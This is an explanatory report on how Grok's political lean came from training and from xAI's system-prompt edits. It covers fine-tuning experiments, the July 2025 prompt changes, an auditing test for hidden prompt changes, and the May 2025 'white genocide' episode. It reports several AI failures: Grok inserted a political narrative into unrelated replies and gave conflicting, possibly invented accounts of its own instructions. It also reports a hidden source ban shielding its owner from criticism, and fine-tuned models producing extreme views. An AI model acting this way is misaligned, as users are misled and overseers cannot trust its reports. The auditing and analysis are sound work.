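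The selection may also be shallower than a political quiz suggests. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarizes research in which models show little prejudice when a question names a person's race, but considerable prejudice when only the use of African American English suggests it. The effect is strongest in models fine-tuned on human feedback, which seem to have learned the acceptable answers to direct questions. Political quizzes consist of direct questions, so they would pick up these learned answers.

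It is safer to say that Grok acquired its left lean in training, since that covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. Most likely, pretraining produced the lean and fine-tuning made it consistent and probably stronger. How much each stage contributed is unknown.

### How fine-tuning moves a lean

A developer can shift a model's political lean without knowing where it came from. Rozado showed this by fine-tuning three versions of GPT-3.5. He trained "RightWingGPT" on 31,848 passages, about 6.8 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), drawn from conservative magazines, books by writers such as Thomas Sowell, and machine-written answers. He trained "LeftWingGPT" on 34,434 passages. Each moved to its intended side of the quizzes, and a third version, built to reconcile the two sides, landed nearer the centre. These datasets are tiny compared with the trillions of words used in pretraining.

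PoliTune, another 2024 project, also studied how the choice of fine-tuning data changes a model's political bias. Khetan and Khetan note that PoliTune scored replies to direct requests, such as asking for an opinion of the Republican Party, so it shows less about how a change spreads to questions that aren't openly political.

Rozado's method was imitation of chosen text. Preference training, which works from pairs of answers, also makes the rejected one less probable. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes a project that used both to make Google's Gemma 3 argue for political parties from their manifestos. Imitation alone, on the project's account, left the model's habit of neutral, encyclopaedia-like answers intact, and hostile questions brought it back. The developers therefore added pairs in which a partisan answer beat a neutral one. Their method, direct preference optimisation, increases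 the quantity

g = β [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this stage, and β is a setting, 0.1 in this project. The strength of the push is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^g). If training has doubled the probability of the partisan answer and halved that of the neutral one, g is 0.14 and the push is only 7 per cent weaker than at the start. The formula has no term for the political centre, so if the pairs all favour one side, training keeps pushing the model that way, even past the centre, until the developer stops training or g becomes very large.

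In the newest experiment, training a model on a small set of economics answers also shifted its politics on other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One version learned free-market answers, another left-leaning answers and a third balanced ones, all in dry academic prose. The researchers then asked about other subjects and had a language model score the political lean of each reply. The free-market version moved right and the left-leaning version moved left on criminal justice and the environment, and to a smaller degree on holidays and food. Their average shifts were 0.19 and 0.17 on the researchers' scale. The version trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so developers can't assume that training a model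 on balanced material will leave its politics unchanged.

Some replies went well beyond ordinary conservatism or liberalism. The researchers asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about...?", each naming a group of people. The original model never gave an extreme answer, but the free-market version did in 28 per cent of samples. Another version, trained on 100 answers about music in the voice of a conservative country fan, did in 51 per cent. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics version produced the argument that real redistribution usually requires violence or the threat of it.

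Graham and colleagues think the model partly infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then replies as that person on every subject. When they put five of the training examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-4.1 moved almost as far on economics, but the right-leaning examples changed its answers little on other subjects.

The effect shrinks under conditions closer to a company's normal practice. After training on equal amounts of economics answers and ordinary assistant data, the free-market version shifted significantly in only two of ten subject areas, although the left-leaning version still did in all ten. Gemma 3 moved less than GPT-4.1, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

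Narrow training doesn't always have a predictable political effect either. For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a researcher trained one copy of a Qwen model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer southern ones, expecting a liberal and a conservative. On nine political questions the two copies answered much alike, with no clear lean, though both occasionally gave radical answers. (Graham and colleagues cite this as a shift in political beliefs, which is true only in that loose sense.)

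These experiments suggest that fine-tuning can easily shift a model's political lean, but that it is hard to shift it by the intended amount and only on the intended subjects.

### xAI's guidelines for its raters

In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the documents xAI gave to new AI tutors. According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, the guidelines told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The guidelines also said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", or suggest that both sides of a debate have merit when only one does. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds, from the same reporting, that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

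The warning about false balance suits a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, but the reported list includes only left-wing faults. Even if it is meant to offset a left lean, the list has no stopping point, so tutors who follow it will keep marking down progressive answers after the lean is gone.

Nobody outside xAI has measured how the guidelines affected Grok, since that would require comparing two versions that differ only in their raters' instructions. The guidelines evidently didn't satisfy Musk. A blogger who tried Grok that February wrote in *Grok Grok* that it had "turned out rather woke" and was strongly opposed to Trump and Musk. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in recent years had been more common than left-wing violence, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media".

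### The plan to rewrite the training text

Musk next proposed changing the training data, which he had blamed in 2023 for Grok's left lean. In June 2025 he said a coming version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. This would mean having Grok revise the documents and then training a new model on the results.

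If pretraining text causes the lean, rewriting that text is the most direct remedy, but the model used to find errors was trained on the text it is supposed to correct. If Grok leaned left, its revisions could carry the lean into the new text, unless xAI first changed its judgement by fine-tuning or instructions. Any overcorrection from that change would then carry into the new text. The amount of text is another obstacle. Dolma 3 alone takes up about four terabytes, though a company could avoid most of the work by rewriting only the roughly 6 per cent of documents with a political slant.

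xAI hasn't shown that it trained any version of Grok on a rewritten corpus. (Grokipedia, the encyclopaedia it had Grok write, is the nearest thing the public has seen.)

On 21 June Musk also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", for use in training. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) found that many of the replies were false, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the replies or how it checked them.

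Careful checking would remove the false statements but not the risk. The answers that Graham and colleagues used were defensible and polite, and 200 of them were enough to change a model's politics on unrelated subjects. A collection of true statements chosen because they offend one side is still strongly political, and a model could learn from it to speak like someone who enjoys giving offence.

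Musk made other promises with deadlines too short for new pretraining. After Grok repeated information from Media Matters, a progressive group that Musk was suing, Musk Watch reported that he told the chatbot, "You are being updated this week." xAI did not say whether he meant a new prompt, different sources or fine-tuning. Musk has said that the company selects training data to improve Grok's legal knowledge and removes text written by other language models, which would limit any lean copied from ChatGPT. But xAI has published little about which political documents it added or dropped, how its guidelines have changed since February 2025, or what fine-tuning it did between versions.

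### Musk on the foundation model

On 12 July 2025, four days after Grok's antisemitic posts, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. In the post, which Maginative reproduced, he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the pretrained model on which a company builds its chatbot. Musk expected the next one, V7, to be much better. The following day he wrote that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one from the right, with little in the middle.

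Ceron and colleagues found a smaller imbalance in pretraining text, with between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They counted centrist and non-political writing together as neutral, so their study can't test his claim about the middle.

Musk's point about the system prompt is plausible, since a tendency in the weights can return when the instructions don't cover a question. But he compared the prompt only with a new foundation model and left out fine-tuning, which moved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 left or right without new pretraining. Fine-tuning also sometimes gave GPT-4.1 extreme views that weren't in the training examples. A new foundation model wouldn't remove that risk, because xAI would still have to fine-tune V7 before people could chat with it.

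## Changing the system prompt: how far Grok's answers moved

xAI changed Grok's system prompt four times between 6 and 15 July 2025, and many of Grok's political answers changed with it. Musk spent hours working on the prompt in the middle of this period.

### What an edit can and cannot change

xAI could change course so often because editing a prompt involves no training. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, gave the same explanation to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, when users noticed a shift in Grok that July.

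How much an edit alters depends on the model. Suppose Grok can answer a question x with a left-leaning reply L or a right-leaning reply R. Adding a sentence s to the prompt multiplies the odds between them by some factor m:

p(R | s, x; w) / p(L | s, x; w) = m × p(R | x; w) / p(L | x; w)

The weights, w, are the same on both sides. xAI chooses the sentence, but m depends on what the model learned in training to associate with those words, and it can differ between questions. Suppose m is 4, so that the sentence multiplies the odds of a right-leaning reply by 4. If Grok gave that reply 40 per cent of the time before, it will now give it 73 per cent of the time. On a question where it did so only 5 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 17 per cent, and most users will see no difference. If m is below 1 for some question, the sentence moves that answer to the left, even if xAI intended the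 opposite.

Editing the system prompt can therefore change which of several possible replies Grok is most likely to give, how blunt they are, which sources it discounts and whether it answers at all. An edit can't add knowledge beyond what the prompt says, and it doesn't change the model's weights, so the old tendency remains in them.

### A fixed answer, a source ban and a general norm

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it put Donald Trump first. Other screenshots showed it naming Musk as well. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI executive who had questioned Rozado about his chart, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases,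 and promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause.

An instruction of this kind fixes the answer to one question. It is the most predictable edit a developer can make, because it should not change answers about taxes or vaccines. But it covers only the questions the developer foresaw. A user who asks who deserves life imprisonment may get the same names, and the developer then has to add another instruction.

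That same month, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Such a ban excludes sources by their conclusion, so Grok would have had to discard a careful fact-check of Musk along with a careless one. A source ban mainly affects answers that depend on search. A model can still repeat a criticism it learned in training, unless the ban also shifts its answers toward what its developer seems to want.

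Babuschkin confirmed the edit and said xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He blamed an employee who thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. He later posted that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said Musk was never involved. According to The Decoder, xAI's reviewers missed the edit before a larger update went live.

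No public evidence contradicts this explanation, but if it is true, one employee could protect the owner's reputation with every user, and the company's checks did not stop it. Babuschkin took the episode as proof that the system was working, since xAI had left the prompt visible and users had caught the problem. The prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which he described as a precaution against Grok accidentally including it in replies.

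After the ban was removed, Grok went back to criticising Musk. When Nolan asked about him, it replied that yes, he "amplifies disinformation". By 13 April, when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump and answered that the largest source was hard to identify. It also questioned the definition of misinformation, much as Musk does. The Decoder got the new answer from both Grok 2 and Grok 3, even after rewording the question and asking follow-ups. Two models with different weights are unlikely to change their answers together by chance. A shared instruction is the simplest explanation, although xAI could also have fine-tuned both.

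Most of xAI's edits in July were general norms of conduct, which don't name a particular question or source. Examples of such norms are "be sceptical" and "do not shy away from politically incorrect claims". They suit a company that wants to change how a chatbot answers in general, because nobody has to list the topics in advance. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the wording which answers will change. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, which owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact, warned that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

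### The edits of July 2025

| Date | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI adds two lines: to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated |
| 8 July | After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt |
| 11 July | xAI tells Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" |
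| 15 July | xAI brings back an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers, and adds that replies must come from Grok's "independent analysis" |

The Decoder dates the first edit to Sunday, 6 July, while Hansen dates it to the Monday. When xAI removed the line on 8 July, it did not remove it from every version of Grok. Grok 4, a newer model released that week, also had permission to be politically incorrect in its prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, and xAI kept the line there for a few days.

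An update in May had already warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media, though Hansen judged the July wording more aggressive. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reprints the Grok 4 prompt, which contains a fuller version of the July wording. There the line about media bias applies to controversial questions that need a search, and it follows an instruction to look for sources representing all parties. The line is defensible, since opinion columns are biased and a model that treats them as fact will make mistakes. But the prompt has no equivalent warning about the posts on X that Grok also reads, which puts newspapers at a disadvantage against posts by strangers.

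The other line includes a safeguard by requiring claims to be "well substantiated". But Grok itself has to judge whether they are, just after reading that media viewpoints are suspect. American writers also mostly use "politically incorrect" for remarks that offend the left, although the dictionary definition could in principle cover remarks that offend churchgoers or army veterans. A model trained on American writing will have learned that association with the left.

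Users complained of a rightward tilt almost immediately. As an example, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a reply in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and pointed to "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's plan for a Republican administration. One reply can't show that the edit was responsible, because Grok might have given the same answer to the same question a week earlier.

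On 15 July, xAI instructed Grok not to base its replies on the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", because Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions. Willison (2025) picked out this passage as the most relevant of that day's changes. The prompt now combined this instruction with permission to offend, which Musk had wanted more than anyone else.

### The New York Times test

In September 2025 the New York Times published a test that separated the effect of Grok's system prompt from random variation between replies. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked Grok these questions through the API, using different system prompts from xAI's earlier versions, and compared the answers. eWeek reported thousands of responses in total, so the reporters must have asked each question many times.

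By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder's summary says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, without saying whether those answers had moved. The Times reports that they had moved left, in a sentence quoted by FlowingData.

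heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers grew more conservative from May onwards, with one interruption. Just after the antisemitic posts, an update moved them clearly to the left, but they swung back within days. Over the whole period, Grok's political positions on different subjects grew further apart.

Grok also reversed its answer on the number of genders. On 8 July it said the number was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two. This answer moved right even though the question was social, which made it an exception to the split between economic and social subjects.

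Nobody has explained the split. One possibility is that Grok followed the instructions literally. A writer who distrusts official sources and values independence may well want the government out of the economy, and may also want it out of decisions about abortion. American libertarians often hold both views, and the survey would count the first as right-wing and the second as left-wing. This explanation fits abortion better than discrimination, because many libertarians oppose the discrimination laws that the left supports. If it is even partly right, the instructions made Grok independent-minded, as xAI wanted, but gave it political views that Musk only partly shares.

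The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the company's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices, which is a reasonable explanation of the difference between the two versions. But Americans who rated replies without knowing their source found that GPT and Gemini pleased liberals more than conservatives, so the business version may lean mildly left rather than be neutral. The prompt may have hidden that lean on some subjects but not on others.

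### Which side has been more violent

Grok's answer to one factual question changed with the system prompt. The Times asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that data and analysis linked the left with "more violent incidents".

Between those dates, in June, Musk complained about "legacy media" over a reply on X in which Grok said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Within weeks, xAI told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased. Neither that instruction nor the one about political incorrectness mentions violence, the left or the right, but under the new prompt Grok gave the answer that Musk's complaint implied he wanted.

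The June reply probably came from a version of Grok with much the same instructions as the May version that refused to choose. If so, similar instructions produced a refusal in the Times's test and a definite answer on X. The difference could be due to the wording of the question, the thread and the posts that Grok had found, or chance. A single screenshot, including any of those Musk reacted to, is therefore weak evidence of how Grok usually answers.

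The two definite answers contradict each other less than they seem to, because "more deadly" refers to deaths and "more violent incidents" to events. A few massacres can account for most of the deaths while adding little to the number of incidents. Three attacks by far-right gunmen, at a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, a Walmart in El Paso in 2019 and a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022, killed 44 people but count as only three incidents, the same as three arson attempts in which nobody is hurt.

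Grok's June answer was sound on deaths, since multiple studies support the statement that right-wing violence has been deadlier, as The Decoder noted. A count of incidents depends far more on what the researcher includes. Counting every broken window at a protest gives a different total from counting only attacks on people, and the researcher must also decide whether to include foiled plots and threats. The statement about incidents could therefore be true under one definition and false under another. The sentence the Times obtained gave no definition or source, so it was poorly substantiated by the prompt's own standard.

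A good answer would have given counts of both incidents and deaths and explained how each was made, but neither prompt produced one. Under the May prompt, Grok asked for neutral statistics when it could have described the existing studies. Under the July prompt, it chose the measure on which the left looks worse and left out the deaths. A reader who saw only the July reply might have learned something true about incidents, but would have come away with a poor idea of who had been killed and by whom.

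### Does the lean yield easily?

The Times test is the best evidence that a few sentences can undo a lean that training put there. The argument runs as follows:

1. Changing only the prompt changed Grok's political answers.
2. The answers moved the way xAI wanted.
3. The 41 questions, as the Times scored them, give a fair picture of Grok's politics.
4. When the answers change, the lean has changed.
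5. So xAI can change Grok's lean easily, by editing its prompt.

It is hard to dispute that the prompt caused the changes. If the weights behind the API stayed the same throughout, only the instructions differed. The swing to the left after 8 July and back by 11 July also looks like the result of someone editing the prompt. However, the reconstruction depends on having the right text, and the published history has at least one gap, which Willison found. The Times may therefore have tested milder instructions than the ones Grok was given on X.

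The version without instructions may also have had a hidden prompt. In October 2026, researchers who queried Grok 4.7 through the API noticed that one request carried about 1,240 extra tokens, enough for about 900 English words, that they could neither see nor remove, Begeek reported. If xAI was already adding hidden text in the summer of 2025, the "unprompted" Grok was receiving it too. The comparison between dated prompts would mostly still hold, since the same hidden text would have accompanied each of them.

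It is much less certain that the answers moved in the direction xAI wanted. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", but on about a third of the questions, mostly the social ones to which that word usually applies, the answers moved further left. The count of questions is also weak evidence of an overall move to the right. Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, which fits "more than half" and "about a third" of 41. If each of those 35 had been as likely to go one way as the other, 21 or more would have gone right about 16 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean the individual changes were accidents, since the Times asked its questions repeatedly. The concentration on government and the economy is better evidence that the edits had a systematic effect, and so is the size of some changes, such as the one about political violence.

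Dividing the 41 questions by subject also leaves few in each group. A third of them is about 14, so dropping three or four on abortion could noticeably change the results on social issues. A different survey might have had more questions on immigration or crime, where a "politically incorrect" instruction could well have a larger effect.

The scoring depends on the Times's own judgement of which replies were more left-wing or right-wing. Some replies are easy to score, such as the two answers about gender, but others are ambiguous. When Grok declines to say who is more violent, citing a lack of neutral statistics, a scorer could place the reply in the centre, leave it out, or count it as a move to the right because Grok used to blame right-wing extremists. Anthropic had a second model repeat its grading of even-handedness for this reason. A second set of raters, ideally from both parties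 and unaware of which prompt had produced which reply, would have made the Times result stronger.

Whether xAI changed Grok's political lean depends partly on how "lean" is defined. If it means a tilt in a model's answers on a stated test, then the Grok that people used on X had a different lean in July than in May. But the edits did not change the model's weights, and the business version, which lacked those instructions, answered much like its competitors. xAI changed how the model expressed its politics in one setting. A critic may call this correction superficial, but it has the same effect as a deeper one on someone reading a reply about political violence.

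The difference matters more to the developer, because a company that relies on the prompt has to keep the instruction in place and hope it works on questions nobody tested. It also has to accept whatever the model associates with the instruction's wording. The argument's last line is stronger than the evidence from July supports. xAI could change many of Grok's answers within days, but it could not control the direction of the change on every subject.

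### Detecting an edit from outside

The Times could reconstruct Grok's history because xAI had published most of its prompts. Many companies keep theirs private, and users may not notice a small change in the replies. Kröger and Barkett, both at Columbia University, give an example in which a model with a plain prompt called abortion a deeply complex issue and listed points of agreement and division. They then told the model to answer as a member of a conservative Christian community and never mention its faith. This time it wrote about protecting "the most vulnerable and defenseless" and making abortion rarer by supporting mothers. The reply sounded reasonable, and nothing in it revealed the instruction.

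Their method adapts a test that Levin and colleagues designed to detect whether somebody had copied a company's secret prompt. The auditor writes a few open questions on a topic, asks each one several times, and later asks them all again. Software turns every reply into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the old and new replies' vectors separately. The similarity between the two averages, s, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

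Some difference will always appear, because the model's wording varies. To see how much variation is normal, the software mixes the old and new replies to each question, deals them at random into two groups and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times and works out

p = (number of shuffles with similarity ≤ s) / (number of shuffles)

If the prompt hasn't changed, the real split into old and new should look like any random split. The test indicates a change if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce groups as different from each other as the real ones.

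Kröger and Barkett tried this test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with prompts that gave the model a religion or made it sympathetic to a political scandal or conspiracy theory. In the political trials, the prompt told the model not to reveal its sympathies, and the questions covered general topics such as inequality and education. They then rewrote Grok 4's real prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. In all, the test detected 444 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons with an unchanged prompt. On Grok 4, it made no mistakes in 50 comparisons.

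All 37 comparisons with a changed prompt used the same heavily rewritten version, which limits what the Grok result shows. Among several other insertions, the rewritten prompt told Grok to prioritise "traditional values" and to check media claims against "biblical values". xAI's edits in July were only a sentence or two. The test is very sensitive and might well have detected them, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

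The test's sensitivity is also its main weakness. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a prompt can produce a detectable shift, so an alarm may mean only that someone fixed a typo. Nor does an alarm show whether the answers moved left or right. An auditor who ran the test daily at the 5 per cent threshold would expect about 18 false alarms a year on a single topic, though a stricter threshold would reduce that number.

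The test also treats the starting prompt as normal. The "neutral" Grok prompt in the experiment already contained the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims. An auditor who began with that prompt would have recorded its answers as the baseline, and might then have reported a problem when xAI removed the lines.

Grok is also hard to test in practice. An auditor can control the prompt through the API, which is useful in an experiment but doesn't show what xAI has done to the bot on X. To find that out, the auditor has to question the bot itself, and its replies draw on what people are posting that day. A big news story could trigger an alarm even if xAI had edited nothing. Kröger and Barkett suggest following up an alarm by comparing the replies with political parties' positions, though they think existing methods for this cost too much to run often and may miss small changes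 of emphasis.

Where xAI allows it, reading the system prompt takes less work than testing Grok's replies. Users found the February source ban by reading the prompt, and could see at once whom it protected. Testing the replies would be most useful for an instruction that isn't in the published files.

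## May 2025: "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, people who tagged @grok on X about baseball, television or their pets got replies about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. xAI later traced the replies to an edit to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The replies continued for several hours but had stopped by Thursday. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that many of them had also been deleted by then.

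### What Grok wrote

One user asked whether a figure for Toronto Blue Jays pitcher Max Scherzer's pay was accurate. Czopek noted that Grok's answer didn't mention baseball. It opened by calling the claim of white genocide "highly debated". Another user posted a video of a kitten playing with drops of water in a sink and got a lecture on the same subject, according to DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. Asked to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite, Grok did so quite well and then turned to farm attacks.

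The number of such replies is unclear, and the deletions have made them hard for outsiders to count. The Daily Beast reported that NBC News had found more than 20, while Ars Technica's *xAI’s Grok suddenly can’t stop bringing up “white genocide” in South Africa* (2025) described Grok's account as ignoring users' requests "en masse".

In most of the replies, Grok did not say that a genocide was taking place. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok gave the number, then added that some people believed the claim but that courts and experts blamed ordinary crime. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025) quotes a passage from this reply in which Grok called itself "skeptical of both narratives". Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, collected four similarly worded replies. According to VentureBeat, Grok put farm murders at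 47 to 49 a year in these replies, called that high for a small group, and said that broader evidence pointed to general crime. Many replies also mentioned "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers.

### What is known about the claim

Genocide legally means acts committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Murders of white farmers would therefore not establish genocide without evidence of that intent. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised killings of white farmers. A High Court ruling in 2025 dismissed the white genocide narrative as "imagined", the Daily Tribune (2025) reported.

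*Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that police data suggest farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the motive in the vast majority. It also cites a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, which found that white South Africans, about 9 per cent of the population, are underrepresented among murder victims. That comparison covers all white people, so farmers, who often live far from neighbours and police, could still be at higher risk, though a higher risk of robbery and murder would not be genocide.

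"Highly debated" was therefore misleading, because it suggests that the evidence is divided. People do argue about the claim, and President Trump repeated it that week. On Thursday, after the episode had ended, Grok's reply to Fortune described the claim as "widely debunked". The edit had apparently changed Grok's description from "debunked" to "debated", though not in every reply. One that VentureBeat quoted on Wednesday said that courts and the media had debunked the claim.

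### Topic insertion

The change of stance was small, and few people would have noticed it if Grok had kept to the questions. The more obvious failure was topic insertion, in which a model raises a subject that the user did not ask about. It can be measured separately from stance:

insertion rate = replies that raise the subject / all replies to questions unrelated to it

A chatbot that has extreme views on abortion but gives them only when asked has an insertion rate of zero. A chatbot that ends every recipe with a fair-minded paragraph on the abortion debate has an insertion rate of 100 per cent, even though its stance is moderate. On 14 May Grok was much closer to the second.

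Tests of political lean usually miss this kind of failure because they consist of questions about political subjects. The recipe chatbot could do very well on a test of even-handedness, even though its users would hear about abortion whenever they asked for a recipe and some would conclude that it was the most urgent issue. Similarly, someone who had never heard of white genocide could have learned from Grok's reply to a question about HBO that it was a current controversy.

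Getting a chatbot to bring up an unrelated topic also takes a much larger change in the odds than shifting its stance. An instruction that multiplies the odds of a right-leaning answer by four can visibly change a chatbot's politics. But if Grok would normally mention white genocide in one of every million replies about baseball, multiplying those odds by 1,000 would raise the rate to only about one in a thousand. Users saw such replies all day, so the new text must have led Grok to treat the subject as part of its task.

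### How one instruction can affect every answer

The @grok bot's system prompt comes before every question, so the model has to infer from the wording whether an instruction applies. It has learned to follow the developer's instructions by default. A condition such as "When someone asks about farm attacks" allows it to set the instruction aside when the question is about baseball. Without such a condition, the model may try to follow the instruction in every reply.

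The researcher Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it called a verbatim copy of the instruction. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025), the text began "When responding to queries" and included an instruction to accept the white genocide narrative as real. Tufekci argued that an employee had wanted a narrow answer to questions about racial violence but got the first four words wrong. But the text also required Grok to reflect this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". If the text is genuine, her explanation works only if the employee meant "unrelated" more narrowly, such as questions about South Africa that don't mention farms.

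The wording of the question also seems to have affected Grok's replies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo she had taken at a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok answered, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial" (The Star, *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?*, 2025). The photo contained no claim, so Grok may have taken "this" to mean the disputed claim in its instructions. The question about Scherzer's pay also asked for a fact-check, and the answer opened in almost the same way. The questions about HBO and the Pope were more specific, and Grok answered them before changing the subject. These are only a few replies, but they are what one would expect if Grok was trying both to follow the instruction and to answer the user.

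In one case, a user posted a photo of a grassy landscape and asked where it was. Grok replied that it couldn't identify the place and that the photo was probably unconnected to South Africa's farm attacks, then discussed the attacks anyway, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

Objecting to the mentions of South Africa could make the problem worse, because the complaint added another mention to the thread that Grok was reading. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described Grok apologising for going off topic and then immediately bringing up South Africa again.

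DiResta compares the episode with one in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. Gemini diversified the Founding Fathers even when users asked for white ones. Google had apparently been trying to stop the system from showing only men when people asked for "images of lawyers". That correction made sense for lawyers, but Gemini also applied it where the historical facts were known. Musk said at the time that the pictures had exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming".

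### Why Grok said it had been instructed

On 14 May a user asked Grok, in cruder words, whether we were all doomed. Grok's answer mentioned white genocide, "which I am instructed to accept as real". A model receives its system prompt along with the question, so a remark like this may be accurate. xAI later confirmed an instruction on a political topic.

However, a model can also make up a plausible explanation, and readers can't tell the difference from the reply alone. Grok gave conflicting accounts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok told CNBC it had not been programmed to promote white genocide. Grok told another user that Musk might have influenced the instruction, but VentureBeat's copy of that reply shows that it was citing a guess posted by an X user.

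Grok gave its fullest account when Fortune asked for an explanation. It wrote that its creators had directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative, that this had conflicted with its design, and that the problem had since been fixed. If xAI had already removed the instruction, Grok could no longer read it and would have based its answer on the thread and on posts on X.

The text that Tufekci obtained has the same weakness, and she acknowledged that Grok might have invented it. Futurism reported that Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, doubted that it was genuine. The text does fit the replies well, because its instruction to "acknowledge the complexity of the issue" would explain why a chatbot ordered to accept a claim kept calling it debated. But Grok's earlier replies were public, and Grok could have based an invented instruction on them.

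Better evidence comes from independent researchers, who produced similar replies by putting a short instruction before their questions, according to Foulds, Feldman and Pan in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*. The instruction was to treat the claims as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". A sentence or two can therefore cause this behaviour, but the exact words someone gave Grok remain unknown.

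### Who changed the prompt

xAI gave its explanation on Thursday night, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of company policy. Whoever made the change had got around the usual review. xAI did not name anyone or give a motive.

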